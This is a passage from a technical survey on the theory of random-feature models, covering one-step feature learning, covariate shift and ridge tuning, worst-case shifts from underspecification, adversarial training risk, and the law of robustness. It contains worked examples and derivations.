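At the top of the range, where the step size is of order $\sqrt N$, a finite list of polynomials no longer describes the features. Cui, Pesce and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step*, handled this case with a *spiked random-feature model*. They start all output weights at the same value, so that every neuron gets the same shift. The first layer then has weight vectors

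$$\frac{w_i}{\sqrt d}+r\,v,$$

where $v$ is a unit vector, $r$ is the strength of the spike, and the random part $w_i$ is the same as in an ordinary random-feature model apart from a slightly larger variance. The extra variance stands in for the gradient's spread-out remainder. The cosine between $v$ and the hidden direction $u$ is the one in the formula above, with $n$ now the number of examples used for the gradient step, and $r$ is proportional to the step size times the length of $b$.

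The spiked model is still a random-feature model in the sense that its first layer stays frozen while the output weights are fitted. Ordinary Gaussian equivalence fails for it because the neurons now share a direction. Cui and colleagues repair it in the same way as Wen and colleagues, by holding the special direction fixed. Let $\kappa=v\cdot x$ be the input's component along the spike. The substitution becomes

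$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{w_i\cdot x}{\sqrt d}+r\kappa\right)\longrightarrow\mu_0(\kappa)+\mu_1(\kappa)\,\frac{w_i\cdot x}{\sqrt d}+\mu_2(\kappa)\,z_i ,$$

with $z_i$ standard normal noise. The three coefficients were constants for untrained features and are now functions of $\kappa$. So the model can bend along the spike, but in every perpendicular direction it can only be linear. Setting $r=0$ gives back the original substitution.

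From this, Cui and colleagues derived a closed set of equations for the test error using the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is very reliable in problems of this kind but is not a proof. They compared the predictions with simulations of the original two-layer network after a real gradient step, at $d=2{,}000$. With a tanh activation and either a tanh or a sine target, the simulated errors lay close to the predicted curves. After the step, the networks had lower error than the best linear model, and using more data in the step lowered the error further. In separate simulations of the spiked model, even a spike of strength 0.2 gave a clearly lower error than no spike.

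The equations also imply a limit on what the model can learn from one step. Even when $v$ matches $u$ exactly, the test error cannot fall below the distance between the target and the best combination of two functions, $\mu_0(\kappa)$ and $\kappa\mu_1(\kappa)$. The activation function and the spike strength determine the shapes of both functions, so tuning the step size helps a little, but more data for the output weights does not remove the gap. This limit comes partly from starting all the output weights at one value. If they start with $m$ different values, the neurons get $m$ different shifts and the model generally has $2m$ functions to combine. Ba and colleagues used the same effect with their normally distributed output weights.

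### Beyond one step

Most of these results describe the start of training, with a simplified second stage, and three omissions matter for real networks.

With $n$ proportional to $d$, a single large step can learn only one direction of a target that depends on several, according to earlier work cited by Cui and colleagues. Later steps could learn more directions, but their gradients would depend on what the first step had learned, so the rank-one calculation would no longer apply. Ba and colleagues also study several small steps. Their Gaussian predictions matched simulations of 50 such steps, but the Gaussian equivalence broke down in longer runs. They also note that for some targets, gradient descent runs for a long time before it starts to align with the hidden direction.

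Reusing the training data is harder to analyse than it may seem. Ba, Moniri, Cui and their colleagues all fit the output weights on fresh examples, which is reasonable as a model of pretraining followed by a new task, but ordinary training uses the same examples for both layers. To see the difficulty, take the learned direction's value on one of the examples that produced it:

$$b\cdot x_j=\frac{y_j\|x_j\|^2}{n}+\frac1n\sum_{k\neq j}y_k\,x_k\cdot x_j .$$

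Since $\|x_j\|^2\approx d$, the first term is about $(d/n)\,y_j$. Each training input's features therefore depend on its own label, noise included, and this dependence does not vanish in the proportional regime. The features of new inputs do not depend on their own labels, so in a ridge regression on the same training examples, the features would appear more informative than they are.

The third omission is depth. The derivation of $b$ relies on a single hidden layer that receives Gaussian inputs directly. In a deeper network, each layer after the first receives the output of layers that also change during training, and the useful features may be nonlinear functions of the input rather than directions in it. Moniri and colleagues cite proofs that three-layer networks learn richer features than two-layer ones, but the one-step formulas do not extend to three-layer networks.

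## Theory of covariate shift with fixed features

A model trained on photographs from one camera faces a covariate shift when it is tested on photographs from another. Tripuraneni and colleagues calculated exactly how such a shift affects the test error of random-feature models in the proportional regime.

The inputs have covariance $\Sigma$ in training and $\Sigma^*$ in testing. The label of an input $x$ is $\beta\cdot x/\sqrt d$, with added noise of variance $\tau^2$ in training. The entries of $\beta$ are independent standard normals, so the distribution of $\beta$ favors no input direction.

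### Linear regression under a shift

Let $s_i$ be the variance of the training inputs along the $i$-th eigenvector of their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and let $r_i$ be the variance of the test inputs along the same direction. The results depend on the shift only through the pairs $(s_i, r_i)$.

Ordinary least squares on the raw inputs, with $n>d$, is the simplest case. The fitted coefficients miss the true ones only because of label noise, and their errors have covariance $\tau^2(XX^\top)^{-1}$. For Gaussian inputs the average of $(XX^\top)^{-1}$ is $\Sigma^{-1}/(n-d-1)$. Weighting the errors by the test variances gives

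$$E_{\Sigma^*}=\tau^2\,\frac{d}{n-d-1}\cdot\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d\frac{r_i}{s_i}.$$

If the training data barely vary along a direction, the estimate of its coefficient is noisy. This noise increases test error only if the test inputs vary along that direction.

Suppose $d/n=0.5$ and $\tau^2=0.1$, and let a third of the directions have training variance 2 and the rest 1/2, so that the average variance is 1. For large $d$ the factor $d/(n-d-1)$ is also 1, so the error is 0.1 times the average of $r_i/s_i$.

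- With no shift, every ratio is 1 and the error is 0.10.
- With test variance 1 in every direction, the ratios are 1/2 and 2. Their average is $\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac23\cdot2=1.5$, and the error is 0.15.
- With test variance proportional to the square of training variance, and the same overall average, the test variances are 8/3 and 1/6. The ratios are 4/3 and 1/3, their average is 2/3, and the error is 0.067.

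A shift can therefore help. In the last case the test data concentrate on what the model has learned well.

### Easy and hard shifts

Tripuraneni and colleagues turned this pattern into a definition. One shift is *easier* than another if the ratio of its test variance to the other's never falls as the training variance of the direction increases, and its average test variance is no larger. A shift is *easy* if it is easier than the unshifted case, and *hard* if the unshifted case is easier. When the average test and training variances are equal, a shift is easy if $r_i/s_i$ rises with $s_i$ and hard if it falls. In the example, equal variance in all directions is a hard shift and the squared variances are an easy one.

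Under this definition, a harder shift never has a lower error in linear regression. It is less obvious that the same should hold for random features, whose nonlinear activation mixes all the directions together. Gaussian equivalence removes most of this difficulty. As long as the average test variance equals the average training variance, the activation function enters the formulas only through $\omega=\mu_2^2/\mu_1^2$, the built-in ridge penalty, which is 0.363 for ReLU when the average variance is 1. Equal scale is a reasonable starting assumption because many practitioners rescale their inputs to a standard variance before training.

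### The exact error with random features

In the ridgeless case with $N>n$, the model learns each direction partially. Averaged over training sets and over draws of $W$, the coefficient it assigns to direction $i$ is the true one times $s_i/(q+s_i)$. The number $q$ acts as a cut-off: the model learns most of a direction whose training variance is well above $q$ and misses most of one well below. Write $m_i=q/(q+s_i)$ for the missed fraction. The cut-off solves

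$$q=\frac dn\,(\omega+A),\qquad A=\frac1d\sum_i s_i m_i .$$

More data lower it, and the built-in penalty raises it. In this notation, the test error of Tripuraneni and colleagues becomes

$$E_{\Sigma^*}=\underbrace{\frac1d\sum_i r_i m_i^2}_{\text{bias}}+g\,\frac1d\sum_i r_i m_i(1-m_i)+\frac{n}{N-n}\,(\tau^2+A)\,\frac{\omega+A^*}{\omega+A},$$

with

$$A^*=\frac1d\sum_i r_i m_i,\qquad g=\frac{\tau^2+C}{\omega+C},\qquad C=\frac1d\sum_i s_i m_i^2 .$$

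The terms after the bias make up the variance, and only the last of them contains $N$.

For fixed training data, this is a weighted sum of the test variances $r_i$ plus a constant. When $\tau^2\le\omega$, the factor $g$ is at most 1 and the weight on $r_i$ is larger in weaker directions, so moving test variance from strong directions to weak ones raises the error. Tripuraneni and colleagues proved more generally, for any width and any nonnegative ridge penalty, that of two shifts with equal scale, the harder one never has a lower bias, and if $\tau^2\le\omega$ it never has a lower total error. Their simulations at $d=512$ agree closely with the predicted errors.

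Later work has extended the exact formulas. *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models* (2025) gives formulas for random features under covariate shift when the model is trained by gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size shrinks to zero. *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples* (2024) treats linear ridge regression on correlated training examples, as in a time series. *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (2024) proves upper bounds for finite samples instead of exact formulas. It shows that overparameterised ridge regression keeps its in-distribution error rate under a shift as long as the leading directions still dominate the test covariance and the shift within them is bounded.

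### Why many shifts cannot be ordered

One shift counts as easier than another only if the comparison gives the same result in every direction, and often it does not. Tripuraneni and colleagues give an example with four equally common kinds of direction. The example includes two shifts that we call P and Q.

| Training variance | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test variance, shift P | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
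| Test variance, shift Q | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Ratio P/Q | 1/6 | 3 | 5 | 2/5 |

The ratio in the last column is 2/5, so neither P nor Q is harder. P would be harder if the ratio were above 5. With ReLU features, the two error curves cross as the width changes, and at a fixed width they also cross as the activation function changes.

The crossing follows from the weights. A very narrow model has learned a little about the strongest directions and almost nothing about the rest, so it does worse under P, which removes nearly all the variance from the strongest direction. A model that has learned everything except the weakest directions does worse under Q, which puts most of the variance in those directions. In ridgeless linear regression with $n>d$, the average of $r_i/s_i$ is 2.9 for P and 4.1 for Q. Which shift is worse therefore depends on the model.

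Tripuraneni and colleagues also bound the error for shifts that cannot be ranked against no shift, using the largest and smallest values of $r_i/s_i$ at or below each level of training variance. For Q, the bounds are 0.86 and 15 times the in-distribution error. They are much tighter when the ratios are only slightly out of order.

### Why the two errors lie on a straight line

In the exact formula, the width appears only in the factor $n/(N-n)$. Tripuraneni and colleagues obtained the formula through a long random-matrix calculation, but Gaussian equivalence allows a shorter derivation.

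1. Fix the training data and one test input $x$. Each neuron produces $n$ feature values on the training inputs and one on $x$. Treat these $n+1$ numbers as jointly Gaussian over the random draw of the neuron. Different neurons are independent copies.
2. Split the neuron's value on $x$ into the part that its training values predict and a remainder. The remainder is independent of the training values and has some variance $v(x)$.
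3. The ridgeless prediction is $y^\top(F^\top F)^{-1}F^\top f$, where $f$ holds the $N$ feature values on $x$. The predictable part of $f$ contributes exactly the prediction of the infinitely wide model, whatever $W$ is.
4. The remainder contributes an error with mean zero and variance $v(x)\,y^\top(F^\top F)^{-1}y$. By the same formula for an average inverse as in linear regression, the average of $(F^\top F)^{-1}$ is $K_X^{-1}/(N-n-1)$, where $K_X$ is the infinite-width kernel matrix of the training inputs.

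For large $n$ and $N$, therefore,

$$E(N)=E(\infty)+\frac{n}{N-n}\cdot\frac{y^\top K_X^{-1}y}{n}\cdot\mathbb E[v(x)] .$$

The middle factor depends only on the training data. The shift affects $E(\infty)$ and the average of $v(x)$, neither of which depends on the width. Both the in-distribution and the out-of-distribution error are straight-line functions of $n/(N-n)$, so each is a straight-line function of the other. As the width varies, the out-of-distribution error changes by a fixed multiple of the in-distribution error, and that multiple is

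$$\text{slope}=\frac{\mathbb E_{\Sigma^*}[v(x)]}{\mathbb E_{\Sigma}[v(x)]}=\frac{\omega+A^*}{\omega+A}.$$

The remainder $v(x)$ is large for inputs in directions that the training data cover thinly. A hard shift makes such inputs more common, so its slope is at least 1, and an easy shift has a slope of at most 1.

For the worked example with ReLU features, solving for the cut-off gives $q=0.283$. The model misses 12.4% of each strong direction and 36.2% of each weak one. Then

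$$A=\tfrac13(2)(0.124)+\tfrac23(0.5)(0.362)=0.203 .$$

For equal test variances,

$$A^*=\tfrac13(0.124)+\tfrac23(0.362)=0.282,\qquad \text{slope}=\frac{0.363+0.282}{0.363+0.203}=1.14 .$$

For the squared variances,

$$A^*=\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac83(0.124)+\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac16(0.362)=0.150,\qquad \text{slope}=\frac{0.363+0.150}{0.363+0.203}=0.91 .$$

The label noise moves both errors along the line and changes the line's intercept but not its slope.

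Researchers had already seen similar straight lines when comparing many trained image classifiers on original and altered test sets. *Overparameterization Improves Robustness to Covariate Shift in High Dimensions* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington) plots one such comparison, with slopes of 1.37 for a hard version of the test images and 0.95 for an easy one. These slopes are for accuracy across different networks, not squared error across widths.

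### How much a wider model loses

The exact formula gives these errors for the worked example, with $\tau^2=0.1$ and no ridge penalty.

| $N/n$ | No shift | Hard shift | Easy shift | Hard minus none | Hard divided by none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3.14 | 3.62 | 2.82 | 0.477 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 0.412 | 0.508 | 0.348 | 0.096 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 0.185 | 0.249 | 0.142 | 0.064 | 1.35 |
| infinite | 0.109 | 0.162 | 0.073 | 0.053 | 1.49 |

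Wider models have lower errors on all three test distributions, and their error increases less under the hard shift. Tripuraneni and colleagues proved that for $N>n$ in the ridgeless case, the gap in error between a harder and an easier shift never grows with width. They describe this as an increase in robustness.

That word needs care because, as the last column shows, the hard shift adds 15% to the error of the narrowest model and 49% to that of the widest. The absolute gap shrinks with width because the wide model has removed the error due to its random weights, which was large on every test distribution. The remaining error comes from too little data in the weak directions, where the hard shift increases the error, and more width does not remove it. A user who cares about the error under the shift should still prefer the wide model, although measuring robustness as a proportional loss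 would reverse the ranking.

### Tuning the ridge penalty

A practitioner usually tunes $\lambda$ on held-out data that resemble the training data, and might worry that a different value would suit the shifted data. For infinitely wide models at equal scale, Tripuraneni and colleagues proved that the same value is best for every test covariance:

$$\lambda_{\text{best}}=\mu_1^2\tau^2-\mu_2^2 .$$

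The best value can be negative, as it can without a shift. In the worked example it is $0.025-0.091=-0.066$. Using it lowers the error from 0.109 to 0.079 with no shift, from 0.162 to 0.116 under the hard shift, and from 0.073 to 0.055 under the easy shift.

At finite width, tuning $\lambda$ on shifted data and tuning it on unshifted data can give different results. Tripuraneni and colleagues compared the two numerically for ReLU features with $d/n=0.5$ and noise variance 1. With $\lambda$ tuned on shifted data, the shifted error falls monotonically as the width grows. With $\lambda$ tuned on unshifted data, the error under a sufficiently hard shift still peaks, but no longer at $N=n$. For $N$ below $n$, the best $\lambda$ for hard shifts is much larger than the best $\lambda$ for unshifted data. Above $n$ the two values are close, and near $N=2n$ they coincide for every shift strength in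 the comparison. Tripuraneni and colleagues could not explain why they coincide there.

The independence from the test covariance also relies on $\beta$ having no preferred direction. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) studied linear ridge regression, which an infinitely wide random-feature model imitates, and also found that the best penalty does not depend on the test covariance when $\beta$ is random in this sense. For a fixed $\beta$, the best penalty can depend on the test covariance. Suppose that $d>n$ and that the training inputs vary equally in all directions. The best penalty for unshifted data is then positive. It can turn negative if the test inputs vary most along the directions that determine the label and the noise is low enough, because shrinking the coefficients then adds error mainly in the directions that affect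 test predictions most.

In this more general setting, tuning the penalty still removes the double-descent peak, as it does without a shift. Patil and colleagues proved that if the penalty is chosen to minimize error on the test distribution, with negative values allowed, that error never rises as the number of examples per dimension grows.

### Conditions for these claims

Ranking the total errors of two shifts requires low noise, $\tau^2\le\omega$. Tripuraneni and colleagues give a counterexample with four times as many dimensions as training examples and $N=16n$. A fifth of the directions have training variance 4 and the rest 1/4. The cut-off $q$ is then about 3.8, so the model shrinks the weak directions almost to zero and picks up most of the label noise along the strong ones. With noise variance 4, each unit of test variance adds about 1.9 to the error in a strong direction and 1.5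 in a weak one, so an easy shift produces a larger error than a hard one. Tuning the ridge penalty restores the order in this example, and provably does so at infinite width. The results on the straight line and the shrinking gap hold without any condition on the noise.

*Equal scale.* If the test inputs are larger or smaller overall than the training inputs, the activation function's average slope may change. For ReLU the slope is 1/2 at every scale. For $\sigma(u)=u\,e^{-u^2}$, an example from Tripuraneni and colleagues, it falls as inputs grow. When the average variance drops from 1 in training to 1/4 in testing, the slope rises by a factor of 2.8, and so do the model's effective coefficients. A coefficient that the model had learned at 90% of its true value becomes two and a half times the true value. Increasing the width can then increase the bias, and even the total error. Tuning the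 penalty on shifted data removes this dependence on width, but an easier shift can still produce a larger error than a harder one.

The in- and out-of-distribution errors lie on a line only when there are more features than examples ($N>n$). When $N<n$, the cut-off $q$ depends on the width, which breaks the linear relation. A very narrow model predicts almost a constant and does about equally badly on both distributions. When $N>n$, a small positive ridge penalty bends the line only slightly.

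### A shift chosen against one model

In these calculations, the test distribution is fixed before $W$ is drawn. Almost every draw then gives the same error, both in and out of distribution. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) reversed the order by first drawing one set of weights $W_0$ and then looking for a shift that would increase that model's error in particular.

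They call a training procedure *underspecified* when it can return many models with about the same in-distribution error but different behaviour elsewhere. For random features, $W$ represents the arbitrary choices in the procedure. In one of their examples, from genetics, a patient's condition depends on a few biological mechanisms, but an analyst sees only the activity of thousands of genes, each a noisy mixture of those mechanisms. The analyst's arbitrary choice of which genes to keep has much the same role as $W$.

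D'Amour and colleagues define the worst shift for $W_0$ as

$$\sup_{P}\;R(W_0,P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_W\,R(W,P)\le\delta ,$$

where $R(W,P)$ is the error of the model with weights $W$ on test distribution $P$, and $P$ ranges over distributions close to the training one. The constraint rules out shifts that would harm a typical model as well. They used the ridgeless model with a noiseless linear target, and shifts that add one fixed vector $x_0$ to every test input. With ReLU features and $d=80$, a short $x_0$ roughly tripled the error of the targeted model and left the error of a model with independently drawn weights almost unchanged.

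Gaussian equivalence explains how such a small change can have this effect. The model acts on $x$ as a linear function with coefficients $\hat\beta_W=\mu_1W^\top a/\sqrt N$, plus noise. Their error, $e=\hat\beta_W-\beta$, contributes $\|e\|^2/d$ to the test error on unshifted inputs with variance 1 in every direction. Adding $x_0$ to every input contributes a further $(e\cdot x_0)^2/d$. If $x_0$ has length 2 and points along $e$, this extra error is four times the original contribution, even though $x_0$ is much shorter than a typical input, which has length $\sqrt{80}\approx9$. A vector of length 2 in a random direction adds about an eightieth as much.

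To construct a shift that has little effect on the other models, we split $e$ into a part common to all draws of $W$ and a part specific to $W_0$, and choose $x_0$ along the specific part. In high dimension, the specific parts of two independent draws are nearly perpendicular, so the shift has little effect on a second model. That model is vulnerable to a shift in a different direction.

The order of easy and hard shifts cannot detect this, because adding $x_0$ changes the mean of the inputs but not their variances. A test on unshifted data cannot detect it either, because the models score the same there. The scatter between draws of $W$ is the term proportional to $n/(N-n)$ in the exact formula, so the part of the error specific to each draw shrinks as the model widens. Very wide models trained on the same data make nearly the same predictions, so a shift that greatly increases the error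 of one will also increase the error of the others.

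## Theory of adversarial robustness with fixed features

An attacker changes each test input separately, after seeing the fitted model. Theorists studying such attacks on random-feature models have either trained the model adversarially and calculated its adversarial risk exactly, or trained it in the ordinary way and proved lower bounds on how steeply its output must vary. The two approaches seem to lead to conflicting conclusions about width, partly because they allow attacks of very different sizes.

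### An exact formula for adversarial training

Hassani and Javanmard derived the exact risk in a paper that appeared in the *Annals of Statistics* in 2024. Their inputs are standard normal in every direction. The label is $\beta\cdot x/\sqrt d$ plus noise of variance $\tau^2$, with $\|\beta\|^2=d$, so the signal has variance 1 and a model that always predicts zero has error $1+\tau^2$. The activation is the shifted ReLU, and $d$, $n$ and $N$ grow in proportion. Adversarial training picks the output weights $a$ that minimise

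$$\frac1{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\big(y_i-f(x_i+\delta_i)\big)^2 ,$$

with no ridge penalty. The derivation has four steps.

1. *Find the worst perturbation.* A shift of length $\varepsilon$ changes the input of a typical neuron by only about $\varepsilon/\sqrt d$, so it switches very few ReLUs on or off. Close to $x$ the model is therefore almost linear, with gradient
$$g(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{Nd}}\,W^\top D_x\,a ,$$
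where $D_x$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. The worst shift points along $g(x)$ or directly against it, and the largest possible residual is $|y-f(x)|+\varepsilon\|g(x)\|$.

2. *Replace the gradient's length by its average.* In high dimension $\|g(x)\|$ is nearly the same for almost every input. In terms of the model's linear coefficients, $\hat\beta=\mu_1W^\top a/\sqrt N$, the average is
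$$\|g\|^2\approx\frac{\|\hat\beta\|^2}{d}+\frac{\|a\|^2}{4N}.$$
The left-hand term is the slope of the learned linear function. The other term comes from the on-off pattern of the neurons, which varies from input to input.

3. *Apply Gaussian equivalence.* The residual $y-f(x)$ on a new input behaves like a normal variable with variance
$$M^2=\tau^2+\frac{\|\hat\beta-\beta\|^2}{d}+\mu_2^2\,\frac{\|a\|^2}{N}.$$
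Averaging $(|y-f(x)|+\varepsilon\|g\|)^2$ over this variable gives
$$\mathrm{AR}=M^2+2\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\,\varepsilon M\|g\|+\varepsilon^2\|g\|^2 .$$
Hassani and Javanmard extended Hu and Lu's proof of Gaussian equivalence to ReLU and to the extra attack term.

4. *Reduce the training problem to a few numbers.* The fitted $a$ still depends on all the training data. The convex Gaussian minimax theorem replaces an optimisation problem that contains a large Gaussian matrix with one that contains only two Gaussian vectors and has the same limit. What remains is a minimax problem over five scalars, which a computer solves quickly.

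With $d=100$, $n=300$ and $\tau^2=0.5$, the adversarial risks of models trained by gradient descent lie close to the theoretical curves.

### How width changes the adversarial risk

Without an attack, the curve shows the familiar double descent and the widest model is best. Attacks change this, and Hassani and Javanmard report the following results for three training examples per input dimension.

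- With noiseless labels and $\varepsilon$ up to 0.5, the risk is lowest at a finite width above $N=n$ and then increases with width. The same happens with $\tau^2=0.5$ for $\varepsilon$ up to 0.05.
- With $\varepsilon$ of 1 or more, the risk rises with width, peaks and falls again, but always stays above $1+\tau^2$. At every width, the adversarially trained model does worse than predicting zero.
- Under attack the peak lies above $N=n$, and stronger attacks move it to larger widths.

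More data does not remove the effect. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ and one of the noise levels tested, the risk increases with width over the whole plotted range once $n$ is 100 times $d$. At another noise level, the best model has fewer features than examples once $n$ is at least 10 times $d$.

An attack with $\varepsilon=1$ is strong in this problem. The true function has a gradient of length 1, so a shift of length 1 can change its value by a full standard deviation. Consider the predictor $c\,\beta\cdot x/\sqrt d$, which uses the true $\beta$. With noiseless labels and $\varepsilon=1$, the formula above gives an adversarial risk of 1 for $c=0$, 1 for $c=1$, and 0.90 for the best choice, $c=1/2$. Once $\varepsilon$ exceeds $\sqrt{\pi/2}\approx1.25$, no $c$ does better than predicting zero. With $\tau^2=0.5$ this threshold falls to 1.02. So for the strongest attacks in the plots, the task itself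 partly explains why the model does worse than predicting zero. The model still fails, because it could have learned to predict zero.

A short calculation in the Gaussian-equivalent model explains why very wide models fail. Each example contributes at least $\varepsilon^2\|g\|^2/2$ to the training loss, so if some choice of $a$ makes the loss tiny, the trained model must have a tiny gradient. When $N$ is much larger than $n$ and $d$, such a choice exists: set $\hat\beta=0$ and fit every label with the noise part of the features. This takes $\|a\|^2\approx n(1+\tau^2)/\mu_2^2$, and the squared gradient is then

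$$\|g\|^2\approx\frac{1+\tau^2}{4\mu_2^2}\cdot\frac nN\approx2.75\,(1+\tau^2)\,\frac nN .$$

The trained model's gradient cannot be longer than this, because a longer gradient would mean a higher loss. Therefore, if training reaches the exact minimum, the model's coefficient vector $\hat\beta$ at $N=100n$ with noiseless labels is at most about 17% as long as $\beta$, for any positive $\varepsilon$. As the width grows further, the model memorises its training labels and predicts almost zero everywhere else. Its adversarial risk then tends to $1+\tau^2$.

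The missing ridge penalty matters here because memorising noiseless labels in this way needs $\|a\|^2\approx11n$, while representing the true linear function needs only about $4d$. With $n=3d$, the first is about eight times the second, so a penalty on $\|a\|^2$ would favour the true function. The curves of Hassani and Javanmard therefore describe unpenalised adversarial training. Experiments from 2026 cast doubt on how far the width result holds in practice.

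### The trade-off between standard and adversarial risk

Standard risk is the test error with no attacker. A model that minimizes it can still be a poor choice under attack. With noisy labels, the predictor $c\,\beta\cdot x/\sqrt d$ shows this for any $\varepsilon>0$. Lowering $c$ from 1 to $1-h$ raises the standard risk by $h^2$, but the adversarial terms fall in proportion to $h$, so a slightly smaller $c$ is always better under attack. With noiseless labels, the true function stays optimal until $\varepsilon$ reaches $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$, because it leaves no residual for the attacker to enlarge.

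Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, calculated the best possible trade-off for linear models with unlimited data. Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, did the same for random features. Their attacker shifts the whole test distribution, subject to a limit on the root mean square distance that inputs move, so some inputs can move further than others. For small $\varepsilon$ the adversarial risk is approximately

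$$\mathrm{SR}+2\varepsilon\,\Big(\mathbb E\big[(y-f(x))^2\,\|\nabla f(x)\|^2\big]\Big)^{1/2},$$

where SR is the standard risk. The attacker gains most where the model is already wrong and also steep.

They minimised weighted sums of the two risks for a random quadratic target with $d=10$, label noise of variance 4, and widths from 250 to 1,000. They used 500,000 inputs to approximate unlimited data. Both risks fell as the model widened, but the trade-off did not shrink. The trade-off was modest. In the conference slides of Mehrabi and colleagues, the standard risks range from about 4.05 to 4.35, of which 4 is label noise, and the adversarial risks range from about 5.15 to 5.5.

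Greater width improves adversarial robustness here, although it often reduces it in Hassani and Javanmard's calculation. Much of the difference is due to the amount of data. With at least 500 examples per feature, the model cannot memorise the labels, and extra features only improve its approximation of the target.

Some problems have no trade-off between standard and adversarial risk. Mehrabi and colleagues also studied linear classifiers for two Gaussian clusters that vary equally in all directions. When the attack is limited in Euclidean distance, the same classifier minimises both risks.

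### The law of robustness

Most models are trained without considering an attacker. For these models, theorists study how steep a function must be to fit noisy training labels. They usually measure steepness by the *Lipschitz constant* $L$, the largest ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that causes it.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower bound on $L$ that applies to almost any kind of model. Scale the inputs to length about 1 and the labels to lie between $-1$ and 1, and let $\tau^2$ be the variance of the label noise. If a model with $p$ parameters has training error at most $\tau^2-\Delta$, then with high probability

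$$L\ \gtrsim\ \Delta\,\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} ,$$

up to constants and logarithms. About $n$ parameters are enough to fit $n$ labels, but fitting them with $L$ of order 1 takes about $nd$. For MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, $nd$ is 47 million.

The proof counts how many functions could fit the noise.

1. To get below the noise level, a function's values on the training inputs must be correlated with the label noise. The average product of the two has to be of order $\Delta$.
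2. Take one function with Lipschitz constant $L$, chosen before seeing the data. On high-dimensional inputs its values stay within about $L/\sqrt d$ of their mean. The probability that it correlates with the noise by chance is at most about $\exp(-c\,\Delta^2nd/L^2)$, where $c$ is a small constant.
3. A model with $p$ parameters can produce roughly $e^p$ distinguishable functions, ignoring logarithms. One of them can fit the noise only if $p$ is at least of order $\Delta^2nd/L^2$. Solving for $L$ gives the law.

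The second step uses *isoperimetry*, the property that any Lipschitz function of the input is close to its mean with very high probability. Gaussian inputs and inputs spread evenly over a sphere have this property. The third step requires the parameters to be bounded by some power of the problem size. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) removes the isoperimetry assumption, but its general bound is much weaker, of order $n^{1/d}$, which is 1.01 for MNIST.

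Three papers from 2026 extend the law. In *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, Shmalo (2026) removed the limit on parameter size for two-layer networks with piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU. Shmalo proved that if such a network has $N$ neurons and fits $n$ noisy labels, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order $\sqrt{n/N}$, up to a logarithmic factor. Bubeck and Sellke had already shown that three-layer networks with unbounded weights can break the law, so the limit cannot be removed for them.

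The proof uses the kink that each ReLU neuron creates in the function along a hyperplane. At a typical point on that hyperplane, no other neuron has a kink, so nothing cancels this one, and the slope jumps by the size of the neuron's effective weight. A function with Lipschitz constant $L$ cannot have a jump in slope larger than $2L$. The function can therefore be rewritten with bounded weights, whatever the original weights were, and the counting argument applies again. Shmalo also constructed ReLU networks of width $2n$ that fit well-separated data with a Lipschitz constant of order 1, so the bound is close to the best possible at that width.

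*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) restates Bubeck and Sellke's law with explicit constants, including a factor of $\Delta/512$ in front of the square root. Since $\Delta$ is at most 1, the bound exceeds 1 only if the ratio under the root is above 260,000. The law describes how steepness scales, but its proven constants are far too small to give a useful number for a real model.

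*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) linked the law to adversarial error. A model that fits its training labels exactly has an adversarial training error of at most $(L\varepsilon)^2$, because a shift of length $\varepsilon$ changes the output by at most $L\varepsilon$. Its adversarial test error is at least $\tau^2$, because no model can predict the noise in new labels. A smooth model that has memorised noisy data can therefore look almost perfectly robust on its training inputs while doing much worse on new ones.

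### Fitting noise with random features

A random-feature model has $N$ trained parameters, so Bubeck and Sellke's law leaves open the possibility that it becomes smooth once $N$ exceeds $nd$. To test this, theorists use the *sensitivity*

$$\mathcal S(x)=\|x\|\,\|\nabla f(x)\| .$$

An attack whose length is a fraction $\rho$ of the input's length can change the output by up to about $\rho\,\mathcal S(x)$, where the sensitivity $\mathcal S(x)$ does not change when the inputs are rescaled. A model is robust in this sense if its sensitivity stays bounded as the problem grows.

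In *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness*, Dohmatob (2021) argued for averaging the gradient over inputs, because a tiny region with almost no data can make the Lipschitz constant huge without making the model much easier to attack on real inputs. Dohmatob proved that if a random-feature model fits noisy labels to below the noise level, its root mean square gradient on unit-length inputs is at least of order $\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors. This holds at infinite width when $n$ is smaller than $d$, and at finite width when $N$ is proportional to $d$. The ridgeless solution with ReLU features attains the bound, so the bound cannot be improved in general. Ordinary linear regression shows the same scaling, which suggests that the linear part of the model is responsible.

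Another of Dohmatob's theorems applies to any fixed first layer, including one copied from a trained network. Its lower bound is $\sqrt{nd/N}$ times a factor that measures how evenly $W$ and the activation spread the inputs over directions. This factor depends only on $W$ and the inputs, so calculating it requires no labels. In experiments, Dohmatob found that the sensitivity of the ridgeless solution can rise and fall several times as the model grows, much as test error does in double descent.

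In *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023) studied very wide random-feature models. They proved that, under certain conditions, the ridgeless solution has sensitivity of at least order $n^{1/6}$ on a new input, however large $N$ is.

- The inputs have length $\sqrt d$ and mean zero, and satisfy isoperimetry.
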